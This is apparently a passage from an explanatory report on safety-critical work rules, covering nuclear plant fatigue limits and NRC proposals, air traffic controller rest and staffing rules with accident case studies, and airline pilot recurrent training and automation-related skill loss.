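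The number of waivers has fallen sharply. Lochbaum summarizes an analysis by the NRC's research office, which found that in 2000, under the old guidelines, some plants issued more than 7,500 waivers and about a third issued more than 1,000. In 2010, the first full year of the new rule, plants nationwide issued a total of 3,800. By 2015 the total was 338, and 54 of those came from a security exercise at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi.

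The comparison with 2000 is rough because the limits had changed. The 91% fall between 2010 and 2015 is more informative, though some of it may reflect the 2011 alternative, which gave plants a simpler rule to meet. The figures also depend on how plants count waivers. Each limit that a person exceeds in each work period counts as one waiver, so four people who each exceed one limit on two successive shifts produce eight. The fall shows that plants can run with few exceptions to the limits, but it doesn't measure how alert the operators were.

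### Declaring oneself unfit, and the ban on relying on hours alone

An operator can comply with every limit and still be exhausted, for example after a night with a sick child. Under Subpart I, workers can tell a supervisor that they are too tired to do the job safely. The plant must then give them at least 10 hours off or assess them for fatigue. Lochbaum reports that the NRC added this protection after it found in 2002 that some plants had made tired people work or fired them for refusing.

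The eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments* requires an assessment in three other situations: when a worker on duty seems less alert than they should be, after certain accidents and other events, and when a worker returns to duty less than 10 hours after an earlier fatigue assessment. The assessor must consider acute fatigue, cumulative fatigue and the time of day.

The rule is also meant to keep assessors independent. Whoever noticed that a colleague looked drowsy may not carry out the assessment. After an accident, the assessor may not have directed the work, assessed the same people in the previous 24 hours or approved a waiver for them, so a manager can't approve extra hours and later certify that tiredness played no part. But the assessors are still company supervisors or fitness-for-duty staff, and the NRC requires no training beyond the general course on fitness and fatigue. A short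 conversation may easily miss the brief lapses that sleep loss causes.

Section 26.211(d) is perhaps the most useful provision for anyone designing a similar rule. It forbids a plant to conclude that someone is fit solely because their hours, breaks and days off were within the limits, so a company cannot answer a complaint of tiredness just by producing a timesheet.

An operator whose timesheet meets the limits may still be short of sleep. A 10-hour break, with an hour's commute each way and 90 minutes for eating and washing, leaves at most six and a half hours for sleep. The operator will probably sleep less than that if the break falls during the day, after a night shift. None of the numerical limits is tighter for night work, so the rule deals with the body clock mainly through the assessment's questions about time of day.

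It is hard to tell how freely workers use their right to declare themselves unfit. One company's report to the NRC for 2018 lists no waivers and 26 fatigue assessments, 20 of them after events and 5 because someone had seemed impaired. So at most one assessment began with a worker's own declaration. But a plant doesn't have to do an assessment if it responds to a declaration by giving the worker 10 hours off, so the total would not include these cases. The low number could equally mean that workers are afraid to speak up or that managers send tired people home without argument.

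### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

The NRC (2026) announced a broad revision of its security and fitness-for-duty rules on June 23, 2026, under an executive order to reduce regulatory burdens. Most of the fitness-for-duty changes concern drug testing, but the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would also change the fatigue rules in three ways.

The first is a new exception for when staff have to stay on site because of severe weather, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure. For up to 60 days, a plant could replace the normal limits with alternative controls like those the NRC allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2020 controls permitted up to 86 hours of work in any seven days, with 10-hour breaks between shifts. A plant that needed more than 60 days would have to apply for an exemption.

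Some exception of this kind is reasonable, since a hurricane can keep the relief crew from arriving while the reactor still needs operators. But the plant would no longer need a waiver for each person, so a supervisor would not have to assess each one shortly before the extra hours begin. Two months is also long enough for lost sleep to build up, and staff living at the plant may sleep badly even during a full break.

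The second change would let supervisors at existing plants assess workers by video, as plants licensed under Part 53 already can. A trained person would have to be in the room with the worker, because a camera can miss physical signs of impairment.

The NRC would also stop requiring annual reports on waivers and fatigue management. Companies would keep the records for inspectors. The agency argues that the small and falling number of waivers shows that the limits work, so the reports are no longer worth the effort. But the NRC knows the number is small because of those reports. According to the rule text reproduced by CustomsMobile, they also show how many people received one waiver, two waivers and so on, which would reveal whether a plant was relying on the same few workers. An inspector who visits one site will find it harder to spot a rise across the industry, and outsiders may not see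 it at all. Of the three changes, this one seems the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

The fatigue changes were not yet final in the latest available account. Public comments closed on July 27, and on September 17 *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) still described the drug-testing part of the package as a proposal.

A separate proposal from May 2026 would loosen the rules further for very small reactors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, their owners could choose a less strict set of fitness-for-duty rules, with more remote observation of workers, and some could design their own program. To qualify, an owner would have to show either that the reactor needs no operator action to keep radiation doses from an accident within a set limit, or that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push doses above it.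 Like Part 53's approach to crew size, the proposal would relax fitness requirements where safety depends less on workers.

### Do shorter hours only add handovers?

A common objection to hours limits is that they reduce fatigue but add risky handovers. The person taking over is less familiar with the situation, and important information may get lost.

The objection about handovers applies to only part of the nuclear rule. The number of handovers depends on the length of shifts, not on how many shifts each person works in a week. A post on 12-hour shifts changes hands twice a day, or 730 times a year, whether the people filling it average 54 hours a week or 70. Moving to 8-hour shifts would raise the total to 1,095, but Part 26 doesn't require that. The rule also excludes handover time from its limits on hours, which removes one reason to rush. NRC staff expect 30 minutes to be enough for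 a handover in most cases.

The best experiments on the question come from American hospitals, where limits on the hours of residents (doctors in training) raised the same worry. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016, Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 surgical training programs to the standard limits or to a flexible policy. The standard limits held first-year residents to 16 hours in a row and more senior ones to 28. The flexible programs could ignore the limits on shift length and on time off between shifts. Residents in both groups could still work no more than 80 hours a week on average.

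The stricter, standard limits disrupted care more often, as critics had predicted. Residents under them were more likely to report having to hand over a patient with an unresolved problem (46% against 32%) or leave in the middle of an operation (13% against 7%). But patients fared no worse overall, with about 9% in each group dying or having a serious complication.

The iCOMPARE trial ran a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programs. Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat flexible hours as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, which is a fairly wide margin when the outcome is death. They narrowly ruled it out, since the data were compatible with a disadvantage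 of up to 0.93 points.

These results count against the claim that shorter shifts always make people safer. They also count against the claim that extra handovers cancel out the benefits of rest, because the trials barely changed how much the residents rested. Basner and colleagues tracked the sleep of about 400 first-year residents in iCOMPARE and found an average of 6.85 hours a day under flexible hours and 7.03 under the standard limits, a difference of about 11 minutes. The trials mostly rearranged the hours within an 80-hour week, and neither included a group working close to 54 hours.

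A reactor operator may spend months watching for a fault that never comes, while a hospital resident is usually busy and has nurses and senior doctors there to catch mistakes. Sleep loss most clearly harms the operator's kind of task. Researchers can detect a small average effect in death rates among thousands of patients, but no plant has enough serious accidents for a similar test. Simulator trials that varied operators' sleep and the quality of their handovers would be more informative.

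In a later hospital trial, Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2020 that residents in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors when their hospitals abolished shifts of 24 hours or more. The residents on the new schedule were also caring for more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. The hospitals had shortened the shifts without adding enough people. A nuclear plant is less able to make this mistake in its control room because the minimum crew stays the same however short the shifts are, so the company has to hire more people.

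## Air traffic control: rest, time on position and limits on traffic

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, using radar, radio and, in airport towers, their own eyes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs most US controllers and writes their rules, many of which it negotiates with their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA).

The nuclear rules set the size of the crew and leave the company to find the people. Air traffic control is more flexible. When a facility is short of controllers, the FAA can order overtime or give one person the work of two, neither of which reduces the total work, or it can reduce the work by letting fewer aircraft fly.

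### Limits on shifts, rest and time on position

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 65.47, bars a controller from working more than 10 hours in any 24 without a rest of at least 8 hours. Within a shift, controllers nominally spend no more than two hours at a stretch "on position", meaning handling live traffic at a screen or tower desk. Both limits appear in *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), a report the FAA commissioned from three sleep scientists. The scientists link the two-hour limit to the vigilance decrement and to the effort of maintaining a mental picture of constantly changing traffic.

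FAA orders and union agreements set the minimum rest between shifts, and this minimum has changed twice in recent years. A midnight shift is one with most of its hours between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m.

| Minimum hours off | Until 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a day shift | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Before a midnight shift | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| After a midnight shift | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Between other shifts | 8 | 10 | 10 |

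The first column comes from an earlier FAA order, and the second from *Basic Watch Schedules*, an FAA notice that rewrote the order after the scientists reported.

### What the 2024 panel found

In December 2023, after a series of near misses and newspaper reports of exhausted controllers, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker asked Mark Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans and Charles Czeisler to review controllers' work and sleep within ten weeks. They visited four facilities, held about 25 meetings and analysed pay records for more than 10,000 controllers.

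The FAA panel found that 442 shifts in the first ten weeks of 2024, around one in a thousand, began after less than 8 hours off, including 192 that began after less than 4. Another 470 shifts lasted longer than 10 hours. One controller worked on all 70 days, almost always at night.

The panel warned that its data needed checking and could not be used to determine why any particular breach had happened. Some of the short breaks may have come just before or after training or office work, which the limits treat differently from handling traffic. The panel also knew of no accident or error caused by one of these breaches.

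The panel was more worried about a legal roster, the counterclockwise 2-2-1, which controllers call the "rattler". It consists of two afternoon shifts, two earlier day shifts and a midnight shift. In a typical version, the controller works from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. on the fourth day and returns at 11 p.m. the same day. The work week ends on the fifth morning, leaving about 80 hours free before the next one. In January 2024, 69% of midnight shifts began on the day the controller had finished a day shift.

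Controllers sleep very little in that gap. In an FAA survey published in 2001, they reported an average of 8 hours' sleep before an afternoon shift and 3.5 before a midnight shift. A 2012 NASA study found an average of 3.25 hours before a midnight shift, and sleep logs from 95 controllers in Miami showed 2.4. Some older FAA studies had found the 2-2-1 schedule no worse than the alternatives, but the panel pointed out that those alternatives, which included five night shifts in a row, were also tiring.

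The panel listed 58 possible improvements and urged quick action on four. It said the FAA should end the 2-2-1 schedule and require enough time off before every shift, perhaps 10 to 12 hours, with more where necessary before a midnight shift. The FAA should also find out why its schedules broke the existing rules, without punishing anyone for past violations. Finally, it should merge its written limits with its fatigue risk management system, a program meant for monitoring tiredness continuously and acting on the results. The National Academies later reported that this program had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, for a workforce spread over 313 facilities.

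### From 12 hours back to 10

On April 19, 2024, Whitaker ordered that controllers get 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, effective within 90 days (Whitaker, *Updated Fatigue Rules*, 2024). NATCA objected that he had not consulted it, and two weeks later the FAA put the order on hold while the two sides talked (FAA, 2024). In July they agreed to keep the same limits and add 12 hours off after a midnight shift and a cap on consecutive overtime assignments (FAA, 2024). The new rest periods began in January 2025.

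The full rules lasted one year. In July 2025 the two sides agreed to suspend the requirement of 12 hours off before a midnight shift for the 2026 schedule, leaving the general 10-hour minimum in place. The FAA issued the formal notice on August 6, according to its *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025), and the suspension took effect on January 1, 2026.

The union's explanation was short staffing. NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, told local representatives in *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) that the rule strained schedules, flexibility and work-life balance at facilities with midnight shifts, and that the FAA needed time to hire. The FAA instead said, in a statement quoted in FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*, that 10 hours of rest matched industry standards and would make busy evenings easier to staff.

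Neither side claimed to have new evidence about sleep. The FAA's comparison with the rest of the industry is also weak here, because a general minimum doesn't account for the body clock. The panel had suggested extra time off before midnight shifts for that reason.

The two-hour difference between a 10-hour and a 12-hour rest rule before a midnight shift probably determines whether facilities can keep using the rattler. If the midnight shift starts at 11 p.m., a 10-hour rule means finishing the day shift by 1 p.m., so an 8-hour shift can start at 5 a.m. A 12-hour rule means finishing by 11 a.m., so the same shift would have to start at 3 a.m., which hardly anyone would accept. NATCA (2024) describes a "fatigue flex-6" option that let facilities avoid this problem in 2025 by having people work only 6 hours before a midnight shift and do the other 2 earlier. That option was due to expire when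 the 2026 schedule began, and if the 12-hour rule had stayed, most 2-2-1 rosters would have become unworkable.

A 10-hour rule may also move some of the lost sleep to the night before the early shift. A controller who gets up at 4 a.m. for the 5 a.m. shift and finishes the midnight shift at 7 a.m. the next day has had perhaps three hours of sleep in 27 hours. The 2012 NASA study found that controllers averaged 5.4 hours of sleep before shifts that started earlier than 8 a.m.

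In 2024 the two sides agreed to look for alternatives that would eliminate the 2-2-1. Under the 2025 agreement, they will only review ways to manage the fatigue it causes, in time for the 2027 schedule. The suspension covers only the 2026 schedule, so as written the 12-hour rule takes effect again when that schedule ends.

### Do rest rules work without more staff?

NATCA (2024) had predicted the difficulty on the day of Whitaker's order. It said that the FAA had not modelled the effect on coverage, that the new rest periods could leave gaps in schedules, and that filling those gaps with compulsory overtime would make the policy "window dressing". It also said that controllers at 40% of facilities had worked a six-day week at least once a month in 2022. The FAA had met its hiring target in 2023 but ended the year with only 15 more fully certified controllers than it started with.

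In the July 2024 agreement, the FAA promised to reduce traffic if the new rules left a shift short of people, according to *New time off between shifts mandate. Big change*, a forum post that reproduces the union's summary. That promise makes a rest rule much stronger, because a staff shortage then delays passengers instead of tiring controllers. A year later the FAA and the union relaxed the rest rule, which suggests that the promise was hard to keep at the scale required.

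There is good evidence that controllers are under strain. The National Academies' *Facility Staffing and Safety* (2025) found that the controller workforce shrank by 13% between 2010 and 2024 while traffic grew by 4%. Annual overtime per controller quadrupled, rising by 126 hours. In 2024, 31% of facilities were more than 10% below the FAA's own staffing standard.

But staff shortages explain less of the overtime than the union suggests. Overtime also rose at well-staffed facilities, and across all facilities it was only weakly related to how well staffed they were. At 71 facilities, traffic fell and staffing improved between 2019 and 2024, yet overtime per person rose by an average of 82%. The tower at Columbus, Ohio, had enough staff by the FAA's standard, but on Mondays it scheduled 27 controllers where the FAA's software recommended 18. Some of its staff complained that they had to work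 six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days.

Poor scheduling also breaks the rest rules directly. The FAA checked its published schedules for 2024 and found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules. The violations were in the planned shifts, so last-minute absences or bad weather didn't cause them. Most facilities build their rosters with software that, according to the FAA, does almost nothing to stop a scheduler from entering a shift that breaks the rules. The FAA panel noted that airlines schedule thousands of pilots each month under stricter limits without breaking them. Better software would be cheap and wouldn't require waiting years for new hires.

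The shortage's effect on safety is harder to determine. The National Academies call the effect of staffing levels on fatigue and safety unproven, largely because the FAA has not shared the relevant data. Accident counts cannot settle the question either. Between 1990 and 2012, investigators named air traffic control as a contributing factor in 66 fatal accidents, under 1% of the total, and most of those involved small private aircraft.

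### When errors happen within a spell on position

Reviews of incident records in the United States and Europe have often found a cluster of mistakes in the first 15 to 30 minutes after a controller takes over. If fatigue over a two-hour spell were the only cause, mistakes should cluster towards the end instead. The early cluster fits the common objection that limits on hours add risky handovers.

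Raw counts exaggerate this pattern because every spell includes a first half-hour, but many end well before two hours. Suppose 100 spells begin and only 25 continue past 90 minutes. Even if the risk of error were constant, controllers would make four times as many errors in the first half-hour as in the fourth. A fair comparison divides the errors in each half-hour by the minutes controllers worked in it, and not every review has done so.

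The early cluster still matters when setting a limit, because the handover objection applies more strongly to breaks than to shifts. Changing controllers every two hours means 12 handovers a day at each position, and changing every hour means 24. Shorter spells would reduce the vigilance decrement but increase the number of risky first minutes. The FAA partly addresses this by requiring a checklist briefing at each handover, after which the outgoing controller watches briefly to see whether the new one needs help. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine whether two hours is right for every facility and time of day, and the evidence supports that recommendation better than it supports any particular limit.

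Two controllers often share a midnight shift and take turns working, so that each gets one long rest. The July 2024 agreement (NATCA, 2024) allows controllers to nap on these breaks once they have been trained to wake up properly before returning to work. But the panel found no minimum length for the break, although a working group had recommended two and a half hours in 2010. A supervisor can also call the resting controller back if traffic builds up. If one of the two phones in sick, the other may get no break, and can't realistically use the right to declare themselves too tired to work because nobody is there to take over.

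### How much traffic one controller can handle

Airspace is divided into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. The FAA gives every high-altitude sector a number called the monitor alert parameter. If forecasts show more aircraft than this in the sector at any one time, traffic managers receive an alert and decide whether to act. The number is a warning level, which controllers may exceed.

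The FAA's baseline values roughly follow a simple formula:

*N* = *T* ÷ *s*

where *N* is the number of aircraft in the sector at once, *T* is the average time each spends there and *s* is the controller's time that each one needs. The values imply an *s* of about 36 seconds. If flights take six minutes to cross a sector, the limit is 360 ÷ 36 = 10 aircraft. If they take nine minutes, it is 15. The baseline stops at 18 however large the sector, and local managers can adjust it by a few aircraft.

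At the limit, ten aircraft enter every six minutes and need 36 seconds each, which uses all six minutes. A controller might manage that for a short peak but not for an hour. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, sets the limit lower. Its simulations add up the time each task takes and treat a sector as full at about 42 minutes of work per hour.

The number of aircraft is a crude measure of load, mainly because *s* isn't constant. An aircraft cruising straight through a sector may need two radio calls, while one descending through crossing traffic around a thunderstorm needs far more. If bad weather raises *s* from 36 seconds to 45, the same six-minute sector can take only 8 aircraft. The controller also has to watch for pairs of aircraft that might conflict. Most pairs never come close, but the number of pairs to consider grows faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft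 make 45 possible pairs, and fifteen make 105.

Researchers have developed complexity measures that count turns, climbs and pairs of aircraft flying close together. These usually predict a controller's workload more accurately than a simple count of aircraft, but they are harder to forecast hours ahead, when traffic managers need them. An aircraft count that everybody understands may therefore be the better trigger for limiting traffic, provided that somebody can lower the threshold on a difficult day.

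Staffing also affects how much traffic a sector can handle. In busy periods a second controller can plan the traffic while the first talks to pilots, and a third can join them. The panel found that when staff are short, a partly trained colleague sometimes fills the second seat, and the first controller has to check that person's work. At other times the supervisor steps in, leaving nobody to oversee the area, or the controller works alone. At night managers combine several sectors into one. The panel also reported that the FAA was retiring the tool supervisors used to forecast busy periods and had no plan to replace it.

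### Cutting traffic to match the staff

When too many aircraft are heading for a sector or airport, traffic managers can space them further apart, send them around the busy area or hold them at their departure airports. Holding them on the ground is usually safest, because controllers don't have to keep parked aircraft apart. Suppose an airport expects 40 arrivals an hour for three hours, but its controllers can handle only 30 an hour. By the end of the third hour, 30 flights are waiting, and the last of them lands an hour late.

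Delays like this only postpone the work, so if the shortage lasts for months, the FAA has to cut scheduled flights. Michigan Public's *FAA and union agree to give air traffic control workers more rest* (2024) reported that the agency had already done so in New York and Florida by July 2024.

The largest such cut came during the federal government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. Controllers had to work without pay, and more of them stayed away as the weeks passed, some to earn money elsewhere. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 of the country's busiest airports, by 4% from November 7, rising in steps to 10% a week later. On November 8 it recorded 81 "staffing triggers", cases in which a facility had too few controllers to handle traffic normally. The next day airlines cancelled about 2,900 flights, far more than the order required, because of staff shortages and bad weather.

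When the shutdown ended on November 12, the FAA held its cut in flights at 6% instead of raising it to 10%. It lowered the cut to 3% on November 15 and lifted it on November 17, after recording only one staffing trigger the day before.

Controllers came back to work once they knew they would be paid, so the flight cuts can't be credited with that improvement. The cuts were also badly targeted, because a uniform percentage at 40 airports gives the same relief to a fully staffed tower as to one missing a third of its staff. Even so, a modest cut can help more than it appears to. Going from ten aircraft to nine reduces the number of possible pairs by a fifth, from 45 to 36. The episode also shows that a regulator can reduce traffic to match the available staff, although this greatly burdens the public, when it is willing to say that staffing limits how much traffic can be handled.

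### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled the airspace from Zurich, had two controllers on duty. One had gone to rest, as was customary on quiet nights, and the other was working two screens and two radio frequencies.

That controller was busy with a delayed flight into a nearby airport and didn't notice that the two aircraft were at the same altitude on crossing paths. He told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on board issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed the collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended.

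In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew kept descending against the instruction of their collision-avoidance system. Unclear international rules about which instruction a pilot should obey contributed to the crew's action. Skyguide's management contributed to the controller's delay, because for years it had tolerated leaving one controller alone at night.

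More staff on position might well have prevented the accident, but several other safeguards had failed too. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual warning of an approaching conflict was unavailable. The main telephone lines were also down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the accident and repeatedly tried to ring Zurich, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller did not know how much of his equipment the technicians' work had disabled.

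Skyguide had two qualified people in the building, so its roster would have passed a headcount. The American midnight shift still relies on a similar arrangement. The FAA forbids combining all positions under one controller until 90 minutes into the shift or 1:30 a.m., whichever is later. After that, one controller may work while the other rests. The panel could find no clear reason for the 90 minutes. A minimum staffing rule for this kind of work has to specify how many people must be on position and what is prohibited when only one is, such as maintenance on the warning system.

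### Washington, 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. One tower controller was handling both the airport's runway traffic and the helicopters passing through. The tower usually assigned these to separate controllers until about 9:30 p.m., but the collision happened shortly before 9.

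An early internal FAA report described the staffing as not normal for the time of day and the amount of traffic, and much of the press coverage focused on the national shortage of controllers. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, identified a broader set of causes and listed the FAA's route design first. A published helicopter route ran beneath the approach to one of the runways, with as little as 75 feet between them, and the FAA had not acted on years of data and warnings about near misses there. The NTSB also blamed the routine reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and the Army's failure to ensure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The helicopter was flying above the route's 200-foot ceiling.

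The controller's workload was another cause. The NTSB found that the high workload of the combined positions had degraded the tower team's performance and awareness of the traffic. The controller told investigators that he had felt a little overwhelmed some minutes earlier, before the traffic eased. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft (seven airplanes and five helicopters). He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but he didn't warn either crew that they were about to collide.

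A supervisor was there to prevent that kind of overload. FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* requires whoever is in charge of a shift to monitor conditions actively and maintain an overall picture of the operation. The supervisor could have separated the two positions as traffic grew, but the tower had no procedure for assessing risk as it changed, which the NTSB listed among the causes. The NTSB also recommended a limit on supervisors' time on position, so the rest rules had not fully covered the person meant to notice when others were struggling. Meanwhile, FAA's *Watch Supervision Assignments* (2025) had revised the policy on assigning supervisors, effective August 1, 2025.

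A more useful safeguard than hiring more controllers would have been a fixed limit, measured in aircraft or in minutes of work, at which the supervisor had to open the second position or turn helicopters away. More controllers would not have moved the helicopter route or corrected the altimeters, and they might not have kept the two positions separate, because combining them was a decision about how to use the people on shift. The NTSB did find that the airport's arrival rate and growing traffic had regularly strained the tower's staff, so the workload problem predated that evening.

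## Airline pilots: repeated training and the minimum crew

A second operator or controller helps only if that person can still do the job. To make sure of this, airlines must train or test every pilot at least once a year, mostly in simulators. They must also put two pilots in the cockpit, although an autopilot does most of the flying. Some manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise. Whether that is safe depends partly on how well someone who mostly watches can take over in a crisis.

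### What keeps a pilot qualified

A US airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly. Every 6 months, the captain also needs either another check or an approved simulator course, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, which reproduces the federal rule. First officers need a check at least every 24 months and a check or simulator course every 12.

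Much of the check covers events that pilots rarely meet in service, such as an approach on one engine or an engine failure during takeoff. Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading.

Pilots need recent experience as well. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A good enough simulator also counts. A pilot who has not met this requirement must make three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

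The examiner is usually a check airman, an experienced pilot who works for the airline and has the FAA's approval. Captains must also pass a line check every year on an ordinary route, and the FAA requires the examiner to be currently qualified on the aircraft.

If a pilot fails part of a proficiency check, the examiner can give extra training on the spot and have the pilot try again. A pilot who still fails may not fly for the airline until they pass. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* describes the same restriction in the rules for business jets with several owners.

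Many large US airlines instead use the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, which lets them design their own cycle of training and tests with the FAA's approval. Pilots still have to pass the tests.

### How nuclear operators requalify

Reactor operators go through a similar process under 10 CFR Part 55, which eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces.

| | Airline captain | Nuclear operator |
|---|---|---|
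| Regular tests | A check every 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course every 6 | An operating test every year, plus a written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months |
| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter |
| Return after a lapse | Three supervised takeoffs and landings | 40 supervised hours on shift, including a full tour of the plant |
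| Examiner | A check airman or an FAA inspector | The plant's own staff or the NRC |
| After a failed test | No flying for the airline until the pilot passes | The NRC may require more training, and proof of it, before the operator returns |

The nuclear rule is more specific about what people must practise. It lists 27 operations and faults, including loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and control rods that won't move. Operators must cover 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, where they apply to the plant's design. A plant can replace this list with a program based on its own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

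The rules on recent experience require a pilot to make three landings, which is a demanding task, while a reactor operator could qualify with 60 uneventful hours on shift. Those hours keep the operator familiar with the plant and its current condition but give no practice in handling an emergency. Landings don't teach a pilot to diagnose a faulty instrument either, so both industries depend on simulators to train for rare events.

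Aviation and nuclear regulators both let employers examine their own staff. A company short of people has a reason to pass a weak candidate, much as a plant short of operators has a reason to grant a fatigue waiver. The main safeguard is that regulators approve the program and can step in. The NRC, for example, can ask to see a plant's exams or give its own.

### Why a one-time course is not enough

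Pilots who stop flying can lose mental skills faster than physical ones, even after good initial training. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

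Ordinary flying also gives pilots too little practice at handling rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 100,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 623 hours a year, the average among the pilots Casner and colleagues later tested, would meet it about once in 160 years. Practicing the fault in a simulator once a year gives that pilot more experience with it than a whole career of flying.

Even someone with a perfect memory would need refresher training, because the system changes. Nuclear operators, for example, must keep up with changes to their plant's design, procedures and licence. Employers can also use repeated tests to find out who has fallen below the standard since qualifying.

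### What pilots forget when the automation flies

Unlike the pilots in the 1971 experiment, who had stopped flying altogether, airline pilots still fly often, but much of that flying is automated. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had an average of 17,844 hours of flying experience. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not offer advice or point out problems.

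The pilots' physical flying skills held up well. During arrivals, they strayed from an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet 2% of the time with the autopilot and 10% of the time when flying by hand, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in this sample. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off, so these skills had lasted with very little such practice.

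The pilots' mental skills were much weaker. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

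The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The percentages below are out of the 16 pilots.

| | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Unreliable airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

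Nearly everyone noticed the faults, but had more trouble judging them and intervening. In the airspeed test, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. After the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the theory that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. But weaker pilots may be more easily distracted, and a study of 16 people can't separate the two explanations.

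The study also has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who fly without automation. It shows which skills were weak, and the researchers infer that those skills had faded, based on the pilots' earlier training and older experiments. Real copilots would probably have caught some of the errors. The results are still useful to an employer planning refresher training, because they indicate that diagnosis and keeping track of the situation need more practice than working the controls.

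### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

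The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reported in 2012 that the airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a normal nose angle and thrust, but they never connected the fault with the procedure for it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Neither had been trained to follow the airspeed procedure or fly by hand at high altitude.

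The stall warning also misled the pilots. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, so the wrong action silenced it, and it returned when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so automation didn't make the accident inevitable. But the accident fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and little practice for them.

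The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had far more experience than either copilot, but he had missed the events that would have explained the instrument readings, and he did not work out what was happening in time.

### Does training for surprise carry over?

After an accident like this, regulators tend to add the event to the training program. This helps if the same event happens again, but the next crew may face something else, or the same fault in an unfamiliar form.

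In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether airline pilots handle emergencies as well when they are unexpected as when they are presented in the usual training format. They gave 18 pilots three emergencies that every pilot practises: a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do once they knew which emergency they were in, but had practised recognizing it much less.

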